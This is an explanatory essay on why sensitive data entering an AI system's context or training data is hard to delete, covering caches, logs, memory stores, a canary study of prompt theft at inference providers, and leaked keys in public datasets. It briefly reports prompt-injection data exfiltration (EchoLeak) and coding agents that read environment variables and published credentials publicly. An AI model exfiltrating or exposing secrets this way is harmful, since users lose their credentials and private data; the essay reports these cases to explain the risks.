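# Why sensitive information that enters an AI system's context or training data cannot simply be deleted

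## What would it mean to delete a secret from an AI system?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. People give these assistants a lot of text, and some of it is sensitive, such as passwords, access keys and other people's medical files. Sensitive information is exposed when it reaches a place where its owner no longer controls every copy, and pasting it into an assistant usually exposes it. An owner who notices the mistake will want to delete the information. What that means is fairly clear for a file on a laptop but much less clear for an AI system, because the information can end up in two very different kinds of place and because "delete" can refer to three different aims.

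### Context and weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, an explainer from April 2025, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make a sensible word more likely, and repeats this over millions of sentences until the model's guesses are good.

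OpenAI adds that the finished model keeps no copies of its training text. This is true in that the weights contain no folder of documents, but some documents can still be recovered from them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that models also memorise a portion of their training data exactly or almost exactly, meaning that the weights store particular examples in a way that allows someone to extract them.

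Once training is over, the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers. What varies is the context: the text that the model receives for one response, including instructions, the conversation so far, files and the results of any searches. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the relation in one line:

$$y \sim p(y \mid P, x; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, P for a prompt containing some worked examples, x for the new question, and y for the answer, which the model draws from a probability distribution. Everything that determines this distribution is to the right of the bar. Changing P produces different answers from the same θ.

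Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers who use Claude, compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. The comparison is good as long as one remembers that the model itself doesn't store the conversation between turns. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that every turn sends the whole context again. If the first message contains a password, the application therefore sends it to the model again with every later message, unless it has cut or summarised the conversation. When an assistant seems to remember a user from an earlier conversation, the product has saved a note and inserted it into the new conversation's context.

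Answering doesn't change a model's stored weights, but reading a context can still be described as a kind of learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running part of a model with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights. These altered weights describe only a single computation. Nothing saves them, and the next conversation starts from the original weights.

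Some experimental systems do save information from the context in their weights, at least for a while. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests models that rewrite some of their own weights as they work through a document too long for their context. In one model with about eight billion weights, 453 million were rewritable. The method is meant to help the weights retain something of the passages that have already dropped out of the context. If a product worked like this, a secret could remain in the weights after the context that introduced it was gone, and the separation between context and weights would be less clear.

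For ordinary assistants the separation holds, so information can be exposed in two ways. Information in a context is at risk from anyone who handles, stores or intercepts that text, whether or not a model learns from it. Information in training data may become part of the weights, which puts it at risk from anyone who can question the model. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, treat these as separate kinds of incident. They describe a model that recites its training data as acting as a store of data. When a provider suffers a breach and a stranger reads the chat transcripts, the model is not directly involved. They also surveyed 1,322 research papers on privacy and AI from 2016 to 2025, and found that 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks from the context through AI agents, which are models that use tools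 on a user's behalf, and two other kinds of incident, so there is much less evidence about these risks.

Text pasted into a chat can enter a model's training data as well as its context. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as updated in March 2026, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, and an opt-out covers new conversations. By default, OpenAI does not train on text from business customers or from developers who use the programming interface. It also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. Still, whether pasted text is used for training can depend on a setting that the person who pasted it may never have looked at.

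### A script with two secrets in it

An invented example helps distinguish the possibilities. A developer at a small company pastes an entire failing script into an AI assistant to ask why it fails. Near the top of the script is a database key, the password the script uses to log in to the company's customer database. Further down is a customer's medical record, with a name, date of birth and diagnosis, which the developer had copied in to test the code. The assistant finds the bug, and a minute later the developer notices that the pasted text included the key and the medical record.

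People sometimes paste real access keys into chatbots, and those conversations can end up in datasets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of real chatbot conversations about code for text that looked like an access key. The search flagged 1,380 conversations, but most of the hits were placeholders such as "insert your key here", and filtering those out left 209. A manual review found real secrets in 111 of them, and in 84 of these the user had supplied the secret. Some people pasted the same key repeatedly, so the 84 conversations contained only 34 distinct keys. This is a small number, and it can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users in general share keys. The researchers declined to publish a list of the keys because some were still in use.

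A search for key-like strings would not find a medical record, but a similar problem has occurred with personal data in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) relays the findings of two Dutch broadcasters. In the autumn of 2025, city staff uploaded personal data about residents and employees to public AI websites, including ChatGPT, mostly from the departments that provide care and support. The council could not establish how much data staff had uploaded, though one of the broadcasters later put it at more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The council asked OpenAI to delete the files, but as of the broadcaster's report in June 2026, OpenAI had not confirmed the deletion.

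### Three aims behind one word

The council asked for deletion in the everyday sense of destroying the copies. The 2025 revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the US standards agency's guide to wiping storage, defines success as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Even for a single disk, success therefore depends on how hard someone is prepared to try to recover the data. The standard also assumes that whoever wipes the disk has possession of it.

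That second condition is the one that tends to fail. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains how this happens in the simpler case of a secret in shared code. GitHub is a service that stores programmers' code together with its full history. An owner can rewrite the history to remove the secret, but the old version may survive in cached pages, in proposed changes that refer to it, and in copies that colleagues and strangers have made. GitHub's administrators can clear the cached pages but not other people's copies. A colleague who synchronises an old copy in the usual way will put the secret back, and someone with an old copy can compare the two histories and see what the owner wanted to hide. The developer's script has all these problems if it was ever in a shared repository, and the assistant has added at least one more copy, on a provider's computers.

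Removing the information's influence on a model is a separate task, because erasing a conversation from a training dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. Bogen and colleagues state that there is no way to find one training example in a model's weights and cut it out. A company can train a new model on the same data without the example, but this is expensive. Machine unlearning is the search for cheaper ways to get the same result. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) defines the goal as a model equivalent to a retrained one, or at least one that behaves like it. Liu compares data in a trained model to a consumable, which its owner cannot get back once it has been used.

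Removal in this sense ensures that the deleted data did not shape the model's weights, but it doesn't ensure that the model will never produce the same information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, which may still produce something that looks like him because models generalise from the rest of their training data. If the database key in the script is a long random string, a model retrained without any copy of the script has practically no chance of producing it. But other documents may mention the customer's clinic, prescriptions or support group, and a model could infer the diagnosis from those. A provider can also add a filter that blocks certain outputs. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and distinguish it from removal, because the weights are still shaped by the data.

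The remaining aim is to make the information useless to whoever holds it. This is almost easy for the database key. If the company runs PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, the server checks each login against a table that holds a scrambled form of every user's password, as PostgreSQL's *Password Authentication* explains. An administrator can set a new password with one command, which changes the entry in the table. If the entry is empty, password login for that user always fails. Either way, the old key no longer works, though it remains in the script, the chat and any dataset that includes the chat. The number of copies makes no difference, because the administrator has changed the system that checks the key.

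Revoking a credential, meaning any data that grants access to whoever presents it, makes the systems that check it refuse it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the procedure for tokens that give one application access to a user's account on another. The application sends the token to the server that issued it, and the server marks it as invalid. The request has to contain the token, so revoking it creates another copy, but this doesn't matter because the copy is about to become worthless. GitHub similarly advises revoking or replacing a leaked password or key first, and adds that this may be enough, in which case cleaning up the repository's history may not be worth the trouble.

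Revocation has limits even for credentials, which it was designed for. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that a revocation may reach some servers later than others, and that some tokens carry their own proof of validity, so a server can accept them without checking with the issuer. Revocation also can't undo earlier access. If somebody used the developer's key before the administrator changed it, that person may have copied the whole customer table, and changing the key doesn't erase the copy.

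### What nobody can reissue

The customer's medical record has no administrator who could cancel it. An employer or insurer who reads the diagnosis can use it without going through a server that could be set to reject it. *It takes a pirate to know one* (Lorenzini, Shaw and Elger, 2022) describes health data as intimate information that "cannot be reset", unlike credit cards, and lists the possible effects of a breach: stigma, discrimination, and damage to people's jobs, insurance and family relations. Making the information useless is mostly not an option for a medical record, so the customer has to hope for the other two kinds of deletion.

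The line between replaceable and irreplaceable information is not sharp. *Regulation of data breach publication* (2022) places the US social security number somewhere in the middle, because changing it is harder than cancelling a payment card by phone. Much also depends on what people use a fact for. Mireshghallah and Li show a real query in which ChatGPT's research mode found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name before they reset a password, but they can stop accepting it as proof of identity, which would make the name useless to a thief. Lorenzini and colleagues report that health records often contain enough information to open a bank account or obtain a loan. Banks could reduce that danger by asking for better proof of identity, but the diagnosis in the record would still be exposed.

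### The question

Designers of AI systems could assume that exposure is permanent. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and so has an interest in the matter, tells developers to treat a leaked secret as "compromised forever". *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping keys out of a model's context in the first place. It also describes how Hugging Face, which hosts models and applications, acted on a similar assumption. In June 2024 the company detected unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored with it, and advised those affected to replace them.

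The assumption is a design rule that nothing important should depend on a copy having been erased. It is not a forecast that every copy will survive, and a provider may well erase its copy of the developer's chat after a month. Evidence for the rule would be that copies regularly survive where owners can neither reach them nor check for them, or that models which have supposedly unlearned something produce it again under testing. A history of trusted deletion methods failing on older technologies, especially disks, would also support it.

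The case for the rule would be weaker if providers could delete data quickly and prove it, or if exact removal from a model became cheap enough to be routine. The rule could also fail in practice if credentials that are easy to revoke keep working for years because nobody revokes them, or if constantly replacing them causes more damage than it prevents. It might even do harm, because a company that treats every exposed record as permanently public has little reason to look for the copies, although each copy destroyed would leave one fewer for an employer of the customer in the example to find.

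## Where does a secret go after it enters the context, and what does clearing the context remove?

By the time the assistant has explained the bug, the database key in the developer's script exists in several places besides the chat window. Some of these copies will disappear on their own within minutes. The developer can delete a few others, and companies the developer doesn't know about may hold the rest.

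### From the chat window to the model

When the developer presses Enter, the application adds the new message and its script to the existing context and sends all of it, as a prompt, to a server. The server splits the text into tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and the model processes them. The application and the provider now each have a copy of the key. If the employer sends its traffic through a gateway that logs requests, the gateway's log contains a third copy.

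A key can take the same path without anybody pasting it, because coding assistants open files by themselves. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, collected all the variables set on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. It had also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. The user may not know that there is a secret to delete.

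While processing the prompt, the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at each of its layers. The model needs them to process each later token, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Many providers keep this cache for a while after the reply because the next message in the conversation will begin with the same text, and the server can then skip most of the work. The cache contains numbers rather than text, but in most current designs, anyone who has both the cache and the model's weights can recover the text. A token's value in the first layer of these models depends only on that token, so they can run the whole vocabulary through that layer and see which token matches.

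Users generally can't delete a cache entry and have to wait for it to expire. In late 2025, Anthropic's documentation listed a default lifetime of five minutes, renewed with each use, and an option of one hour. OpenAI's ordinary cache entries expired after five to ten minutes of inactivity, and an extended version lasted up to 24 hours. If the developer resends the message without the key, the server creates a new entry, and the old one stays until it expires. The cached copy is probably the least worrying because it is short-lived and hard to access.

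If the assistant has tools, the key can also leave the provider. To test the script, a model may put the key into a command, a search query or a request to another company's service, and each recipient then has a copy under its own retention rules. A model may also hand part of the job to sub-agents, which are separate model runs with their own contexts. The main agent writes their instructions, so if a sub-agent's task is to check the database connection, its instructions will probably include the key. Clearing the main agent's context does not clear the sub-agent's.

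### What the delete button reaches

The application saves the conversation so that the user can return to it, and the delete button acts on this saved history. In late 2025, OpenAI promised on its help pages that a deleted chat would disappear from the user's account at once and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI had already separated the chat from the account or had to keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's limit for removing deleted chats from its back-end storage was also 30 days. Under Google's rules for its Gemini app, human reviewers read a sample of chats, and Google kept those chats for up to three years, even if the user had deleted the originals.

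Providers also keep logs to catch abuse, such as requests for help with malware. OpenAI's API logs could contain prompts and responses, and the company kept them for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic kept chats for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them. A broken database script is unlikely to trigger such a system, but the developer can't check whether it did.

Backups delay deletion further, because companies tend to overwrite them on a schedule instead of searching them for one customer's file. Google's general policy for account data allowed about two months for deletion from active systems and up to six months for encrypted backups. Some chats also enter training datasets, which pose different problems.

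Even when a provider does delete a user's data, it may therefore take months. The user also has to trust that the provider has done it, as Eindhoven's council found.

### Clearing, editing and compacting

Coding agents give users further controls for sessions that last hours, because the context fills up and the software has to make room. These controls are forms of context purging, which removes text from the model's next input.

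One example is context editing, which Anthropic introduced in September 2025. When the context passes a set size, the server replaces the oldest tool results, such as the contents of files the agent has read, with a short placeholder just before the model processes the prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer's application keeps the full, unedited history. If the agent had read the key from a file, the key would no longer be in the model's input once that result was cleared, but the application would still have it. If the developer had pasted the key in a message, context editing would not remove it, because a user's message isn't a tool result.

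Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary that the model writes. The model might well include the key in that summary if it seems useful for later work, as it could in a session about a failing database connection. The key then remains in the context after the original message is gone. Starting over with an empty context avoids this problem, but it doesn't delete every copy. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the command for clearing a conversation leaves the old transcript on the developer's disk, by default for 30 days, so that the developer can resume it.

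Purging the context is still useful. Without it, the application would send the key to the provider again with every message, and the model could copy it into replies, files and tool calls. An attacker could also trick the model into revealing it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack named EchoLeak, in which a specially written input caused a commercial assistant to send out data from the applications connected to it. An attacker can't extract a key this way if it is no longer in the context or in anything the agent can open. Purging reduces the risk of later leaks, but it has no effect on copies that other systems have already made.

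### Asking the model to forget

When a developer types "please forget that password", the request is added to the context and the earlier message containing the password stays there. The model may then decline to repeat the password, but it still computes its answer from text that includes it, and a differently worded question may get the model to reveal it. Xu and colleagues class this as suppression and note that a refusal is not enough to establish removal.

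Asking a model to forget something can work, at least partly, in products that give the model a tool for managing saved notes. The request may cause the model to call the tool, and the application then deletes a note. In ChatGPT, as of late 2025, the chat in which the user first mentioned the fact was a separate record, and OpenAI advised people to delete both the note and the chat. The company could also keep a log of deleted notes for up to 30 days. The model's assurance that it has forgotten something is poor evidence that the application deleted the note, but a user can check the list of saved notes.

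### Deleting from an agent's memory

Memory files are easy to delete in the simplest design. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude ask the developer's application to create, change or delete files in a certain directory, and the application stores them. The developer can search that directory for the key. If the key is a long random string and the search finds nothing, the files do not contain it in its original form.

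A secret is harder to remove from other designs. Many company assistants use a vector store, a database that splits documents into passages and saves each one with a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the assistant can find relevant passages. If the developer's script was in a folder that feeds such a store, deleting the script leaves its text there until the software updates the store. Conversely, in OpenAI's version, removing a file from the vector store leaves the uploaded file in place, and the developer has to delete it separately.

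Xu and colleagues describe a system as a set of components (model, context, caches, indexes, memories, tools, other agents) joined by arrows. An arrow means that one component copies from another, derives something from it or may be influenced by it. A request to remove the key has to cover the component that holds it, everything derived from it, and everything that could restore it. In the example, this would include the agent's note about the database, the summary of the session in which it wrote the note, the passage in the vector store, and the backup from which an administrator might later rebuild that store.

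They then define what it would take to say that the removal r has succeeded:

$$\mathsf{Pass}(r)=1 \iff V_{p,a,h}\le\epsilon_p,\quad Q_h\ge\eta_r,\quad D_h\le\kappa_r$$

V is the deleted item's remaining influence, which the tester measures along every path p by which the item could resurface, under every kind of access or attack a, and at every time h after the deletion. Q is how well the system still does its other work, and D is how much its unrelated behaviour has changed. The tester sets the thresholds ε, η and κ beforehand. All the conditions must hold for every combination tested, and a missing test leaves the claim unsupported even if all the others pass.

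The time h matters because a deleted secret can return. Suppose the developer deletes the key from the agent's notes and a search no longer finds it. That night, a scheduled job copies the shared code repository into the vector store again, including the old script that contains the key. A test run that afternoon would have passed, but the same test would fail the next morning.

If a system records where its memories came from, it can look up which summaries drew on the developer's message and delete or rewrite them. Without such a record, somebody has to search for the secret, which works well for a random string but not for a diagnosis that an agent has paraphrased as "the customer can't work full time at the moment". Xu and colleagues also suggest replaying the system's history without the event, where this is feasible, and comparing the result with what the system holds now. This would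 catch paraphrases, but it requires a detailed log of the original history, which would also contain the secret.

These methods work only on systems the operator controls. The survey distinguishes the part of a request that the operator can inspect and change from the part it can't. By its account, an outside company's acknowledgement doesn't prove that the company has removed anything. After reviewing research up to August 2026, Xu and colleagues concluded that tests of models alone are not enough to show removal across a system's external stores and later updates.

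### Companies in between

The company that offers an AI assistant may rely on other companies to run the model behind it. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the second security incident at Fireworks AI, a company in the supply chain of the note-taking product Notion, exposed data that included some Notion users' AI chats. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers another leak, at the AI service 302.ai, which included private chats and business documents. Deleting a chat in an application does not by itself delete a transcript that another company has kept.

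Businesses have tried to deal with this through zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing them. ZDR kept content from approved OpenAI API customers out of the abuse logs, for example. Some services let customers request it for each prompt through a setting. If every company that handles the data keeps this promise, most of the copies described above are never made. Until recently, however, customers had almost no way to test whether companies were keeping it.

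### Two million prompts with bait in them

The best evidence so far is Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, which sells security products, so it gains when companies worry about their suppliers. He also created Metasploit, a well-known toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canaries, secrets planted only to reveal whether someone has read them.

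KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes bait that included web links, internet host names and access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts in which Amazon logged every action. No legitimate system had a reason to log in with any of these secrets. Each secret was unique, so Dragos could trace any use of it to a single prompt and to the model, router and privacy setting chosen for that prompt.

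This identifies the request that leaked, but several companies may have handled it. Moore's team therefore built "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the computers between two points on the internet. The team put the address of an image in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. They also sent slightly broken requests. Each router on the way wrapped the error message it received from the next one, so the team could unwrap the message to see the chain of routers. They traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they couldn't identify.

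Dragos found attackers inside three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Those requests included a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent only once. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. If so, the theft may have happened before the provider applied any retention setting, and no promise about storage could have prevented it. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some with the ZDR setting.

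The attacker tried some keys within hours. After logging in, the attacker listed the stored files, searched the services where AWS customers keep other passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access after the original key stopped working. The stolen keys were used to make tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Secrets sent to two of the providers turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker had apparently broken into both. On 1 November this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, to confirm that the stolen keys still worked. A few hours would have been enough for the developer in the example, who noticed the mistake after a minute, to change the database key, but a developer who noticed the next morning might have been too late.

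Other people read the prompts without breaking into anything. On one marketplace, anybody can offer to run AI models, and requests go to the cheapest seller. Some sellers set low prices, logged the requests they received and read them. They seem to have been private individuals with home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, tried by hand to log in with passwords from two prompts, then used the same machine to try several AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a router that was forwarding some of its customers' traffic there without notifying them. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

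A third group of findings concerned a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. Among prompts marked for ZDR or no data collection, the share was about two thirds. Links were also opened when Dragos had sent the prompt to an American company that hosted the lab's models. In one case, somebody posted a link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had shown the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with an American provider, which was still fetching a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

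The AWS keys are stronger evidence of theft than the links. Someone who logs in with a stolen key and then looks for more passwords is a thief, but a link may be opened by a thief or by a program that checks links for malware without anyone seeing them. The Feishu case is stronger than the other link evidence because it shows that the prompt's text, or at least the full link, was still stored weeks after the request.

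It seems unlikely that somebody stole the list of canaries from Dragos itself. A thief with the whole list would have had no reason to use only the keys that went to one provider during a few short windows, or to limit attempts to download private code to the models of one lab.

### Providers where nothing happened

Readers can't use the study to find out which AI services are safe. Dragos has not named the services it tested or the three that attackers had entered. Even if it had, a canary that nobody touched would prove little about whether a service is safe.

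For example, suppose a dishonest employee reads a fraction r of the prompts passing through a provider and tries a fraction u of the keys in them. The chance that any one canary fires is r × u. If 1,000 canaries go through the provider and none fires, then by a standard rule of thumb r × u is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the employee tries only one key in a hundred, r could still be as high as 30%. The rule also assumes that each prompt is an independent trial, but the October thefts came to light in a few short windows, and a tester who sent no canaries during such a window would have seen nothing.

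The type of bait also determines who responds to it. Criminals who want cloud accounts will try an AWS key, though careful ones may recognise an empty account as a trap and leave it alone. Someone collecting medical records would ignore the key, and a company that quietly kept prompts for training might never open a link. Dragos's results are therefore a lower limit on how many prompts outsiders read, and they can't be used to calculate a rate for the industry. They do show that a ZDR setting can fail in practice, and that customers and even providers may not notice.

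### What the companies did

On 22 November, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to outside providers, responded with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company announced that it had removed three providers, taken ZDR status away from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. An endpoint is roughly one model as offered by one provider. Some of the 125 lost their status only as a precaution, so the number overstates what Dragos found. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and will ask for assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. It hasn't named the three providers, and neither it nor Dragos has disclosed whether they are the three that attackers had entered.

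Three providers have published their own accounts, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, compares. They describe three quite different failures:

| Provider | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of prompt samples | Mainly those of 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July 2026, to three models |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections, and could read requests during processing | Those to one model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November 2026 |
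| Novita | A routing error sent more requests to MiniMax's own service than customers had been led to expect | Some requests to MiniMax models, no dates given |

Together AI's case resembles the developer's mistake. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had authorised the collection of prompt samples for software testing. Its agent then put the credential for those samples into a public code repository. An intruder used it to download the samples, including five of the researchers' decoys, which exposed the credentials in other people's prompts. Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

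On 26 November, Reuters reported that the Chinese lab was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). OpenRouter had already emailed its customers a warning that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax's models and the replies. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, adds that test links were opened between 40 and 130 hours after the prompts, and that customers were advised to replace their keys.

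According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), MiniMax said a security system had automatically opened links in requests from outside companies to scan them for threats. It said it had deleted the links, ended the practice and found no evidence that full conversations had leaked. The explanation is plausible for many of the openings, but a scanner that opens a link days later has to store it until then, which is hard to reconcile with zero retention. The explanation also doesn't account for why, after the link-opening stopped on 22 October, somebody tried to download private code collections that the prompts had mentioned. MiniMax did not comment on these attempts or on the Feishu chat.

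Atlas Cloud, an American company that offered MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told users of the M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash models to treat any secret they had submitted as compromised. The advice was sensible because neither Atlas Cloud nor its customers could inspect MiniMax's storage, and a customer can replace a key without knowing who has read it. The advice was of little use to customers who had submitted medical records.

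### When a court forbids deletion

Even an honest provider with good security may be unable to delete a chat. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users. They argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence, since people who had used the chatbot to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

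On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, until the court ruled otherwise. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, and applied to the free and personal paid versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI stored the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

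OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. If the developer had pasted the script in June 2025 and deleted the chat immediately, OpenAI could have kept the copy long after the 30 days without doing anything wrong, and the developer would have had no way to object.

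For more than four months, this order covered the chats of hundreds of millions of people, though very few of those chats were evidence in the newspaper's lawsuit. It did not extend to customers with ZDR agreements, for whom there were no logs to preserve. This is an advantage of ZDR, because a court can order a company to stop deleting records much more easily than it can recover text the company never stored.

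### Sealed hardware and local models

Two technical methods offer more assurance than a company's promise. The first, confidential computing, runs the model inside a protected part of a processor, which keeps the data in its memory encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also produces a signed description of the software it is running. A customer's application can compare this description with the published code and withhold the prompt if they don't match. In principle, the provider then can't log the developer's key.

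This protection can fail if the software running the model has a flaw. NEAR AI, which sells this kind of service, reported in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. The intruder could run code on one server and, on 8 November, could have watched requests as they were processed, including confidential ones. The encryption keeps out the operator and the host machine, but the program has to handle readable text, and the intruder was inside the program. The signed description would not have helped, because the flaw was in the software the server was supposed to run.

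The intruder also retrieved chat histories and logs from 18 agents on an older system that lacked the protected hardware, and two customers' access keys were exposed in logs. NEAR AI revoked the keys and repaired the flaw on all its servers. Confidential computing still removes an important risk, since a curious reseller like the one in France would have seen only encrypted data. It does little to protect the history, memory files and backups that an application keeps elsewhere.

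The developer could instead run an open model on the company's own computer. No provider, router or marketplace would see the prompt, and there would be no outside logs for a court to order preserved. This is the most complete solution available, and it may be worthwhile for medical records even though it usually means using a weaker model or buying expensive hardware. The developer still has to make sure that the local assistant doesn't search the web or call outside services, because either can send the key off the computer.

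Local software also makes copies. It may save transcripts, memory files and a vector store, and the operating system may write parts of the software's working memory to disk. But the company owns the machine that holds these copies, so it can look for them, and it has possession of the storage, as NIST's guidelines for wiping storage assume. It would also need to check whether the laptop's backup service had already uploaded the chat folder.

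## How do secrets get into training data and out of a model?

Logs, caches and memory files have an owner who could delete them, but once a secret is in a public training dataset, anyone can download it, republish it or train a model on it. In June 2026, the security company Truffle Security published the largest search for secrets in such data that it knows of. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the search covered the public datasets on Hugging Face, which totaled 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files. It found 221,303 different leaked credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

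Truffle's software tested whether a credential was live by trying it on the service that had issued it. For an AWS key, for instance, it sent Amazon a request to identify the key's owner, and 3,343 keys passed this check. The team then looked at metadata, such as the size of a database, but did not open any files.

Truffle Security sells secret scanning, and *TruffleHog partners with Hugging Face to scan for secrets* describes how Hugging Face came to run Truffle's scanner on uploads. The company therefore gains from alarming results. The main figure is still fairly reliable because every key counted had to pass a login test, but it is probably too low because the scan finished cleanly on only about 670,000 of 815,000 repositories.

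Many of the live keys open nothing of value, but others could be used to do serious harm. Truffle found 8,594 working database logins, many of which led to tutorials and side projects, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But each of 223 GitHub tokens would have let a stranger change the code in every repository its owner could write to. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which Truffle estimates covers about 3.7% of the world's population.

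### How one paste reaches a thousand datasets

One of the AWS keys, which belonged to a Brazilian lending company, leaked much as the developer's database key did. Somebody pasted code containing the AWS key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, and other datasets mirrored it about 18 times. A key for Infura, a service for blockchain applications, spread much further. It entered through WildChat, another collection of chats, and Truffle found it in 1,131 datasets, at 10,162 places in their files.

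Researchers compiled both collections from free chatbot websites that told users their conversations might be released. Text pasted into an ordinary ChatGPT account doesn't go directly into such collections, although the provider may train on it privately.

Most of the other secrets came from public code and web pages. The Stack, a very large collection of public code, contains 51,571 distinct live keys, counting its copies and variants. Dataset builders download a collection like this, filter it for their own purposes and publish the result, usually with the keys still in it. As a result, 44% of the live keys were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in at least ten. Truffle found the same 19,977 keys in two nearly identical uploads of one code dataset. Every live cloud key that Truffle could trace had come from someone other than the dataset's publisher, so the keys' owners probably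 did not know that these datasets existed.

Web pages supply fewer keys, but some of those keys are repeated many times. TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset* covers an earlier Truffle scan of about 400 terabytes from Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers train on. The scan found nearly 12,000 live secrets. One key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains, according to Daily Security Review's *12,000 API Keys and Passwords Found in AI Training Datasets*.

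Revoking the Infura key disables every copy at once. Ayrey says so, but also writes in the same article that revoking the key at its source does nothing about the other 1,130 copies, which is misleading. Hugging Face emails people when its scanner finds a live key in their uploads, though many don't act on the warning. A medical record in the same chat couldn't be revoked, so somebody would have to find the publisher of each dataset and persuade them to remove it.

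### Reading a dataset and questioning a model

Anyone can search a public dataset for keys with ordinary software, and the search returns the exact string. Getting the same key out of a model trained on that dataset is much harder, because the weights may not have stored it and models also generate fake keys that look just as convincing. But a model can reveal secrets from training data that outsiders can't search. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama keep their training data private, so an outsider looking for secrets in it has to prompt the model.

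Truffle scanned datasets but didn't test any models. Ayrey says that leaked keys also end up in model weights, but the scan isn't evidence of this, and a key in the training data won't necessarily end up in the weights.

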